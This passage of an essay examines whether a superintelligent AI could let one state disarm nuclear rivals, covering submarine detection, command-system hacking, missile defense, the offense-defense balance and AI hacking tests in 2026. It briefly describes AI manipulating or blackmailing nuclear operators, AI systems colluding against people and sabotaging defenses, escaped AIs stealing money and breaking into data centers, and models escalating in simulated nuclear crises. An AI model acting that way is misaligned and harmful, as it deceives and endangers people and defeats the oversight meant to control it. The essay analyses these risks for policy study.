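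Countries that are far behind may attack before a rival gets that far. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia, with a weak AI industry but a large nuclear arsenal, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a state would have less AI of its own to lose if countries sabotaged each other's projects. An understanding between the United States and China wouldn't bind it and might alarm it further.

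Another way to lower the risk is to make coming second less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the danger comes from the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the systems around AI more resilient, drawing on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

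This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and his coauthors want data centers to stay vulnerable, so that every government knows it could stop a rival's project. A country that made its AI industry resilient would be harder to intimidate and less likely to panic, but its rivals would lose their means of stopping its AI projects and would have to rely on their other defenses, above all nuclear weapons.

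## Could a leader disarm nuclear-armed rivals?

Nuclear weapons let weak countries resist much stronger ones. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as rich as North Korea, yet the United States can't force Russia or North Korea to give up anything they care about deeply. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, give these examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours about their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence. They expect even a country with a large AI lead to face similar limits unless it can take away its rivals' ability to retaliate.

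### What a disarming strike would have to destroy

A country has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces would survive a first strike and could still do unacceptable damage in return. Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay underwater for months, and one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places, a practice the American public would probably not accept. Silos are easy to find, but only a very close hit will destroy the missile inside. None of these weapons is much use without an order to fire, so governments also build command systems of satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio links to detect an attack and pass on the order.

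An attacker has to defeat nearly all of this within minutes. If it destroyed every silo and truck but missed one submarine, it could still lose dozens of cities. This risk has so far made a disarming strike against a major nuclear power irrational, however large the attacker's advantage in other weapons.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that this protection was already weakening. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017. At the 1985 rate, an attacker would have needed 25 warheads for a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo. At the 2017 rate, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about two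 silos intact on average, if the misses were independent.

Lieber and Press also note that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that this line of argument gave no valid technical reason to doubt the safety of American submarines. Both claims can be true, because Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, while American ones sail straight into the open ocean. Lieber and Press think powerful countries can still protect their forces but weaker ones will struggle. A leader in AI might therefore be able to disarm North Korea long before it could disarm Russia.

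### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The most obvious way AI could help is by combining faint signals from many sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that this would work. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware so cheap by the mid-2030s that a leading country could afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

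Missile submarines are very hard to find in the ocean. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and submarines are getting quieter as background noise increases. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew having detected the other boat. Better analysis can pick a weak signal out of noise only if the signal reaches a sensor.

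The countermeasures are fairly simple. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, keep its boats in home waters that it can defend, or choose patrol routes at random. James Fearon observes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that no AI could predict a commander's private coin flip. Random routes stop an attacker from working out in advance where a boat will be, though they don't hide it from sensors.

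Mobile launchers are more exposed, because satellites can photograph roads. The United States already collects more images than its analysts can study, and AI is good at searching them. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missiles for weeks, and a study commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors and computers have improved enormously since then, but the attacker would still have to find every launcher at about the same time, deep inside enemy territory, and hit each one before it moved. The area to search grows with the square of the distance a launcher might have traveled, so doubling a truck's speed quadruples that area. The defender can also conceal launchers cheaply with tunnels, decoy trucks and nets over roads. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*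 summarizes the view of Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks AI may improve deception enough to make the battlefield harder to understand.

Slow procurement is a bigger problem for the defender. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI made research on submarine detection ten times as fast, searchers could make 110 years of progress at the old pace during the 11 years it takes to build that submarine. Winter-Levy cites an expert forecast that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years, but at that speed 20 years of progress would take two.

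Decoys and new patrol routes matter because a navy can introduce them much faster than a new submarine. Generous and colleagues doubt that changes to existing weapons would be enough. They propose preparing a wide variety of other ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit this could start an arms race.

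### Silencing the command system

An attacker could also try to stop the order to use the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could hack the satellites that detect missile launches. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to disable a warning system outright, but expects AI that is good at finding software flaws to help them confuse or delay it. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, mainly because a short delay could give the attacker time to destroy the weapons.

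Much of a nuclear command system is hard to attack. The American system has more than 150 parts, which use different software and radio frequencies, and some aren't digital. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 meters underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear hit. A hacker would probably need access to the system for a long time before an attack, and the victim might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a war.

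Governments can cut their most important computers off from outside networks. Delaney gives this as one reason even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can also issue instructions in advance. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if an attack seems to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders.

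These arrangements make an attack on the command system much less useful, and possibly suicidal. If a submarine commander or a system like Perimeter treats silence as evidence of an attack, jamming the enemy's communications could cause the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent. A technical failure that cut off communications could also cause a launch.

### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker with missile defense would not have to destroy every weapon in its first strike, because it could intercept a few in flight. Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the defense has less than 30 minutes to detect them, predict their paths and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

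A missile defense works much better after a successful first strike. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead. Against 300 warheads, about 30 would get through. If a first strike had left the enemy only ten, the defense would have a 35 percent chance of stopping all of them, and on average one would get through. The defense would probably stop less than 90 percent of the 300, because a large attack can overwhelm it.

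Firing missiles has usually been cheaper than intercepting them. In Pimpale's example, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defense can't keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse. But that would be a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts that even without better robots, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating engineering and paperwork, which would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

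Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving than a tenfold cut. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive only because of the engineering behind them. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, even though its components may cost a few thousand. That makes large savings plausible, but a tenfold cut without better robots seems optimistic.

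The rival can also add decoys, which cost much less than missiles, and attack space-based interceptors. Most of these interceptors will be over the wrong place at any moment because they orbit the Earth. The rival would probably have time to prepare, since nobody can secretly put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit.

Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal target. Fearon suggests that a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. That might preserve deterrence, but it would be extremely dangerous, because an accident, a theft or a mistaken order could destroy a city in peacetime.

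### Influencing the people in the chain

Amodei also fears that AI could influence the people who operate nuclear weapons. It might persuade, bribe or blackmail them into ignoring an order, or convince them that the order is false.

An attacker would have to identify those people and approach them without anyone noticing. If it approached 100 people and each had only a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Submarine crews on patrol are especially hard to influence because they receive very few messages. Even without advanced AI, governments can require two people to carry out each critical step, change who works together, and confirm orders with codes that don't depend on recognizing a voice.

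Political leaders are easier targets, since there are few of them and they spend their days talking to people and reading advice. Fearon concedes that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. He is right that such an AI would threaten everything a government does. It would also give its owner a way to defeat a rival's deterrent without finding its submarines.

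Amodei describes a slower way around the deterrent. Surveillance and propaganda might bring a country under foreign control without any obvious moment for a nuclear response. Or an attacker might invade with drones, betting that the victim wouldn't start a nuclear war to stop them. Winter-Levy replies that attempts to coerce nuclear-armed countries with sanctions, hacking and propaganda have a poor record. That record is good evidence about the methods governments have tried, but weaker evidence about propaganda from a system far more persuasive than any person. The threat to retaliate still protects a country best against invasion or destruction, because an attacker is most likely to believe it in those cases.

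### How complete would the strike have to be?

Suppose a country has 20 separate retaliatory forces, such as submarines or groups of launchers, and any one of them could do unacceptable damage. If an attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each force, its chance of destroying all of them is that number raised to the 20th power. The table also covers a country with 100 such forces.

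| Chance of destroying each force | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An attacker that is 95 percent reliable against each of 20 forces will usually fail to destroy them all. It needs to be about 99.95 percent reliable against each to have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 20. Having more forces also helps the defender a lot. If the attacker is 99 percent reliable against each force, going from 20 forces to 100 reduces its chance of destroying them all from 82 to 37 percent.

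Assuming independence makes the defender look safer than it is, because real forces share weaknesses. All of a country's submarines might make the same faint sound or depend on the same communications software. In the extreme case, where a single flaw decides whether all the forces are destroyed or none are, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each force also has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 20. Superintelligence might be especially good at finding such flaws. The risk of shared flaws is the best argument for keeping different kinds of weapons. If the 20 forces were of three kinds with unrelated flaws, the attacker's chance of destroying them all would fall from 95 to 86 percent, and separate designs within each kind would reduce it further.

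Shared flaws can also hurt the attacker. If two warheads each have an independent 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, together they have a 99 percent chance. But if the same guidance error would make both miss, the second warhead adds nothing.

Experts disagree about whether the strike has to be complete. Winter-Levy describes an academic view that even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other 90 percent would hardly matter. Russia has roughly 1,700 warheads on its long-range forces, so 10 percent would be about 170. American policymakers have long favored "damage limitation" because they consider losing two cities very different from losing 20. A leader who expected war anyway might accept a strike that left five enemy warheads instead of 300, but if the leader could keep the peace, provoking retaliation with even five would be terrible.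 Delaney expects dozens of warheads to survive even an ambitious attack on a major power.

### A plan nobody can test

The calculations above assume that the attacker knows its chances, but it can learn many of them only by attacking. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, but no country can practice destroying its rival's real submarines even once. An attacker can rehearse parts of the plan, as the United States did when it trailed Soviet submarines, but it can't rehearse finding and destroying every target at once. It also can't safely test its malware on the rival's real command system, because the rival might think an attack had begun.

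Simulations help only if their assumptions are right. Suppose an AI system calculates a 99.9 percent chance of success against each of 20 forces, which gives a 98 percent chance of complete success. If there is a 10 percent chance that it has overlooked something and the real figure for each force is 90 percent, the overall chance drops to about 89 percent. That is below the roughly 96 percent an attacker needed in the earlier example with devastating retaliation. The defender can add to these doubts by faking signals and behaving oddly during missile tests, so that the attacker's AI learns from false data.

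Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A sensible president would want to know how the system had ruled out decoys and undetected weapons. A superintelligent system might have a long record of correct predictions, which would make its claim more believable. But its record in other fields would still be weak evidence that it was right about a secret arsenal whose owner was trying to deceive it.

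These difficulties make a reliable disarming strike against Russia, China or the United States unlikely in the near future, but they are less reassuring if there is a very rapid intelligence explosion. Fearon argues more generally that complexity, missing information and the variety of ways to deliver a bomb would defeat even a superintelligent attacker. Amodei thinks nobody can know what powerful AI will be able to do or which defenses will work against it, so relying on the deterrent is too great a risk. Fearon has the better argument about methods people can describe, but Amodei is right that nobody can know the limits of methods they can't. Their advice is similar, since Amodei also wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure.

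### The fear of being disarmed

A government can't wait until it is sure that its deterrent has failed. It has to judge what its rival can do, and the most worrying advance might be invisible. Everyone will notice if a country covers the sea with sensors or fills space with interceptors, but its rivals may never find out if it only uses better AI to analyze intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such advances could open "windows" in which one side has an advantage before the other adapts. Because a rival can't tell when such a window has opened, it may also fear one that doesn't exist.

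A rival that feared a disarming strike might decide to launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An officer who believed that AI had made small, precise disarming strikes possible would have less reason to dismiss such a report. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments that fear losing their weapons must take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

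Shortening decision times to guard against a disarming attack could easily add more risk than it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm occurs about once a decade and has a 1 percent chance of causing a launch. If shorter decision times raised that chance to 10 percent, the risk of an accidental nuclear war over the decade would rise from about 1 to 10 percent. If an accidental war and a disarming attack are equally bad, shortening decision times makes sense only if it lowers the chance of a disarming attack over the decade by more than nine percentage points.

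A state that fears for its command system might instead let lower-ranking officers launch weapons without further orders. An attacker would then gain less by killing the leaders, but more people could start a war by mistake. Delegating the decision to AI would be even faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. But in September 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warned that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop". An officer with two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation might count as a human in the loop but have very little influence on the decision.

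*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which leading AI models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. The other side backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and it often escalated in return. Nobody could die in these games, so they reveal little about how presidents would behave. But they suggest that a government shouldn't assume a model will become cautious when its opponent mentions nuclear weapons.

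The most dangerous response is to attack early. A state that expects to lose its deterrent in a year may think it has to use its weapons, or destroy its rival's satellites and data centers, while it still can. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that such a state might feel it had to strike first, and Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they believe about AI even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks the long uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage in effect argues the opposite, that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners. A faster race also leaves a frightened government less time to add decoys, separate its computers or check whether its fears are justified.

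A leader with no plan to attack would find it hard to calm a rival's fear of attack. It could limit its interceptors and let inspectors count them, but it couldn't prove that its AI had not found the rival's submarines. The rival could better protect itself by spreading out its forces and adding different kinds of weapons, but the leader might see those precautions as preparation for a first strike.

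## With new weapons, would attack beat defense?

A superintelligent system might invent weapons that nobody has thought of. For Herd's scenario to happen, at least one of them must work against defenders who also have superintelligent help, some of whom have nuclear weapons. Whether that is likely depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

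### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the offense-defense balance in 1978. He defined offense as having the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own (quoted in Fearon 1997, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*). Jervis argued that states fear each other more and fight more often when offense has the advantage. Later writers turned his definition into a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage.

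A weapon that helps one attacker win doesn't necessarily favor attack in general. German tanks overran France in 1940, but by the 1970s NATO and the Soviet bloc both had large tank armies, and many analysts thought the defender had the advantage in Central Europe. Fearon argues that when only one state has mastered a new weapon, the balance of power has changed, but the offense-defense balance may be the same as before. The distinction matters for superintelligence because much of the fear concerns a leader whose rivals haven't caught up. Once rivals have the same weapons, the danger mostly passes if those weapons favor defense between equals, but all sides remain in danger if they favor attack.

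The balance between attack and defense also depends on who the opponents are and on the kind of attack. The Course Correct, a blog that discusses catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend $3 for every dollar Nationplace spends on defense. But Countryland is flat and exposed, so to defend itself it must spend $6 for every dollar Nationplace spends on attack. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but attacking is the better use of its money. Attacking is also the better use of Nationplace's money, because each dollar it spends offsets $6 of Countryland's spending when it attacks and only $3 when it defends.

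Defenses against one enemy can also encourage another to attack. In the same example, a third country called Stateground has a contagious biological weapon that it has never dared to use on Countryland, because the disease would spread back across the border. Once Countryland builds an impenetrable wall, Stateground can use the weapon without worrying that the disease will spread back.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that even within the field of cyber conflict, writers use "offense-defense balance" to mean the chance of war, the amount of damage, the cost of each side's work and several other things. It concludes that an overall verdict on which side has the advantage probably isn't very useful.

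Easier attack doesn't always bring more war, either. Fearon finds that European wars between 1648 and 1789 were frequent, long and indecisive, which suggests that defense had the advantage. Wars between 1815 and 1914 were fewer, shorter and more decisive. He suggests that rulers who could lose everything in one campaign were more reluctant to start one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when attacking is very hard. They do worst at an intermediate level of offensive advantage, where they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. Fear of losing everything would do little to restrain an owner who was nearly certain of winning, or whose backups were out of reach.

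### Tyre's conditions for acting first

Eli Tyre's case for an early pivotal act holds only if the contest favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can prepare the attack with few resources or in secret. Otherwise the first owner of a very powerful AI could wait and rely on defense.

A difference in intelligence could matter even if attack and defense are otherwise evenly matched. Tyre imagines two AI systems that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. If the less capable system can make up the difference with a few extra drones, industry and resources matter most, and a slightly smarter newcomer is no great threat. If it would need a thousand times as many drones, even a small lead in AI is dangerous.

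How hard a weapon is to build matters because other states can ban one that takes years of visible work. Nuclear weapons strongly favor attack in the sense that nobody can reliably stop them from landing. But they require scarce materials and large facilities, and only nine countries have them. A weapon that anyone could make from a design and a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment would be almost impossible to ban.

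Tyre thinks both conditions will probably hold because the attacker can pick whichever kind of attack is worst for the defender, which is a form of adverse selection. The defender therefore has to be ready for every kind. If there are ten possible kinds of attack, each with an independent 10 percent chance of favoring the attacker, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one does. With twenty kinds, the chance is about 88 percent. Tyre expects each new generation of AI to make more kinds of attack possible, so a world that was safe one year might not be safe the next.

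His own notes include a reader's reply that Russia could choose from many ways of attacking Ukraine in 2022 and still failed to conquer the country. Success on one front may also decide very little. German submarines seriously threatened Britain's supplies in the First World War until the British organized their merchant ships into convoys, and Germany lost the war anyway. Ukraine attacked a very weak front in June 2025, when it secretly trucked 117 small drones close to Russian air bases and struck the bombers there. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft, but the war continued.

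Tyre was unsure what to make of this reply, but thought one possible answer was that most attackers want to take something rather than destroy everything. Russia could have annihilated Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that had been its only aim. An owner trying to prevent any future rival from arising might be less restrained. He also suspected that people mostly remember close contests, because hopelessly one-sided ones end quickly or never start. These answers are reasonable, but they apply best to an attacker who doesn't mind ruining what it wins. An owner who wants its rivals' chips and factories intact has fewer methods available.

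Technology has changed enormously without giving attackers a lasting advantage. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers still haven't taken over the world's networks. New weapons have often helped attackers only until someone found a countermeasure. Tyre suggests that superintelligent systems might foresee whole chains of weapons and countermeasures, and build only the weapons that would still work at the end of the chain. But in Herd's scenario, an advantage lasting a few months would be enough for the attacker if the victory were permanent.

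In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) develop the idea of the weakest front into what they call the single domain theorem, according to which defenses in all other domains are useless if attackers can win in just one domain and that win is sufficient for a takeover. The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows from the meaning of "sufficient". The disagreement is about whether winning in any single domain would be sufficient. A deadly enough disease might be sufficient against a country without nuclear weapons. Against Britain or Russia, the attacker would also have to keep submarines from firing, and a disease that spreads over days or weeks wouldn't reach a crew already at sea.

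Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that strong defense in one area can compensate for weak defense in another. Cannons made castles nearly useless, but he doubts that warfare as a whole came to favor attackers. A strong defense can compensate for a weak one only if it can block the same attack. For example, a field army can protect a town whose walls no longer can, but secure software can't protect people from a biological virus.

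### When both sides get more powerful

AI could also change the balance by giving both sides more of what they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that this often helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their clearest example is the search for software flaws, where an attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it.

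Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and both sides search at random without knowing what the other has found. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker has on average *A* × (100 − *D*) ÷ 100 flaws that still work. When both sides search equally well, the result is this:

| Flaws each side finds | Working flaws the attacker has, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
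| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first because it mostly finds flaws the defender has missed. Later the defender misses so few that the attacker has fewer to use. A lead in searching also matters. If there are 100 flaws and the two sides search independently, an attacker that finds 90 against a defender that finds and fixes 50 has, on average, 45 it can use.

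An attacker may need only one flaw, though. When each side has found 99 of the 100, there is still a 99 percent chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed. So the model supports optimism only if defenders can find practically every flaw, and keep doing so as programmers add new code.

Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if both used similar AI tools. If both found flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker who searched no harder than the defender would never have a usable one. This helps rivals of equal ability, but it wouldn't protect a follower from a leader whose system could find kinds of flaws that the follower's couldn't.

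Their model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern. The front has ten places to attack, each with room for one division, and each defending division can stop two attacking ones. If both sides have one division, the defender has to spread it across all ten places, so the attacker can mass its forces at one place and get 0.8 of a division through. With three divisions on each side, the attacker can fill three places and get 1.2 through. With five, none get through, because the defender has half a division at every place, which is enough to stop a full attacking division. In 1944 the Allies kept German troops spread along the French coast by deceiving them about where the landing would be. This wouldn't have worked as well if Germany had had enough troops to hold every beach strongly.

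Defenders catch up in this way only if they can cover every route completely and that coverage stops the attack. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. If it stops 90 percent of missiles, as in the earlier example, multiplying both sides' forces by a hundred lets a hundred times as many missiles through. A wall of interceptors dense enough to block every path would be hard to build, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

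Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the leading technology companies can be expected to do so, but many other organizations may not. A small water utility gains nothing from an excellent AI tool for finding flaws if nobody there runs it or installs the repairs.

Technology can change the balance by increasing investment in an existing contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that it can also change how that contest works or create a new one. Superintelligence would probably do all three. For example, a country might secure its software just as its rival invented a weapon that didn't use software at all.

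### Cyber, biology, drones and nanotechnology

Barten and Martin judge that biology currently favors attack strongly and cyber conflict favors it moderately, while the balance for physical attacks depends on the situation. They call these ratings speculative. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) write in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor attack in one domain and defense in another. They think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

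In the long run, the case for defense is strongest against cyberattacks, because once someone writes a software fix, copying it to a billion machines takes almost no effort. For some programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that whole classes of flaws are absent, and AI could make such proofs much easier. But people can still reveal passwords, and flaws in chips may be impossible to fix without replacing the chips.

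*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is especially sensitive to the relative speeds of attack and detection. Suppose an intruder must pass ten layers of protection and has an even chance of getting through each before an alarm goes off. About one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If AI doubles the intruder's speed and nothing else changes, the chance of getting through each layer might rise to two in three, and about one attempt in 58 would succeed. The defender would then need about 17 layers to restore the old odds. Defenders can also slow everything down, for instance by requiring a person to approve large transfers, and attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

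**Biology.** A pathogen spreads by copying itself, but a vaccine has to be given to people one at a time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing took until December. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would become more than 8 billion after 33 doublings, before even a 100-day vaccine was ready. A smarter AI system may not help much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable protein predictor might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

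Defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen look more promising. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and masks and cleaner indoor air stopped 70 percent of infections, each would infect only 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Those measures would work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, but they have to be in place beforehand. Disease also has serious drawbacks for an owner trying to defeat a rival government. It is slow, might spread to the owner's own country, and leaves the rival's computers running.

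**Drones.** Swarms could let an attacker overwhelm an expensive target with cheap weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a scenario in which millions of small drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. They think defense is more promising against drones than against missiles, because defending drones could hover around the target, coordinate, and each attack several enemies in turn. A defender with enough drones might fill the airspace. They call this plausible but far from certain. Building that many drones would take a lot of manufacturing, so a larger industrial base might matter more than a small lead in AI.

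**Nanotechnology.** Tyre's example of a weapon that meets all his conditions is a tiny machine that copies itself like a bacterium and kills people. Building it might take very little equipment, and immune systems might not recognize it. Nobody has built such a machine, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible. Defenders might also have more options than the example allows, such as detecting the machines early. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that machines copying themselves fast enough to consume the living world would give off a noticeable amount of heat.

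### Would defenders have the new technology too?

Buterin's main complaint about stories of AI conquest is that only the attacker gets better technology in them. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* quotes his objection that the scenario lets the leading AI improve rapidly while everyone else's abilities "stay in roughly the same place." He argues that if AI could cure most diseases, people would also have much better ways to detect and resist new ones.

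Vitalik Buterin wants those defenses to be widely distributed. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, he says that defense should "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. Hunting down every potential attacker requires one power to watch everyone, and a hostile AI could take over that power's surveillance system and use it to attack.

A reader in the same discussion asked why anyone should expect the armor to exist in time. After Covid-19, governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses against the next pandemic. This is a strong reply, because a defense protects nobody until it is built. But it also means the outcome depends on politics as much as technology, and a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might spend far more on defense than governments have spent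 on pandemics.

Buterin's argument has another weakness, but it matters less here. In *AI 2027*, the leading systems cooperate against people, so they could sabotage any defenses they helped design. In Herd's scenario, each system obeys its owner, and China could develop defenses without relying on American AI. But most countries would have no such system and would have to trust someone else's.

Defenders may also have to follow rules that attackers ignore. Barten and Martin point out that a hostile AI can steal money, use it to hire people, and break into data centers. A private company's defensive AI can protect its clients' servers, but it usually can't legally break into the attacker's. An AI police force could go further, but only inside its own country and only after someone had broken the law. If an AI army acted abroad, it might start a war.

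Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He expected people with well-behaved AI systems to be reluctant to let them do anything illegal or drastic, even if nothing milder would stop a dangerous one. He was worried about AI that had escaped human control, but an AI system's owner would also have an advantage over more scrupulous owners if he were willing to let it take such actions.

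The legal problem is smaller between governments, because both sides have armies and spies with permission to act abroad. The defending government still has a harder job, because private companies run most of its country's power plants, banks and data centers. Its rival can attack them without anyone's permission, but the government can't simply order all of them to install new software overnight.

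### AI hacking in 2026

Of these domains, only cyber has much direct evidence from recent AI systems. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also done so, in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better at the task.

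The tests show that AI can take over a poorly defended network without human help. They are much weaker evidence about a military network with experts watching it. The test network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it while the models worked, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

OpenAI's next flagship model was apparently more dangerous. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cyber, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to rate its models. Under the 2025 version of that policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High," the level below, in February.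 The seven months between the two ratings are only a rough guide to the pace of progress, because OpenAI rated its own models and made the February rating as a precaution.

Both companies restricted access to their models. Anthropic announced in April that it would give Mythos Preview only to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had similar tools. OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. It limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access gradually for defenders.

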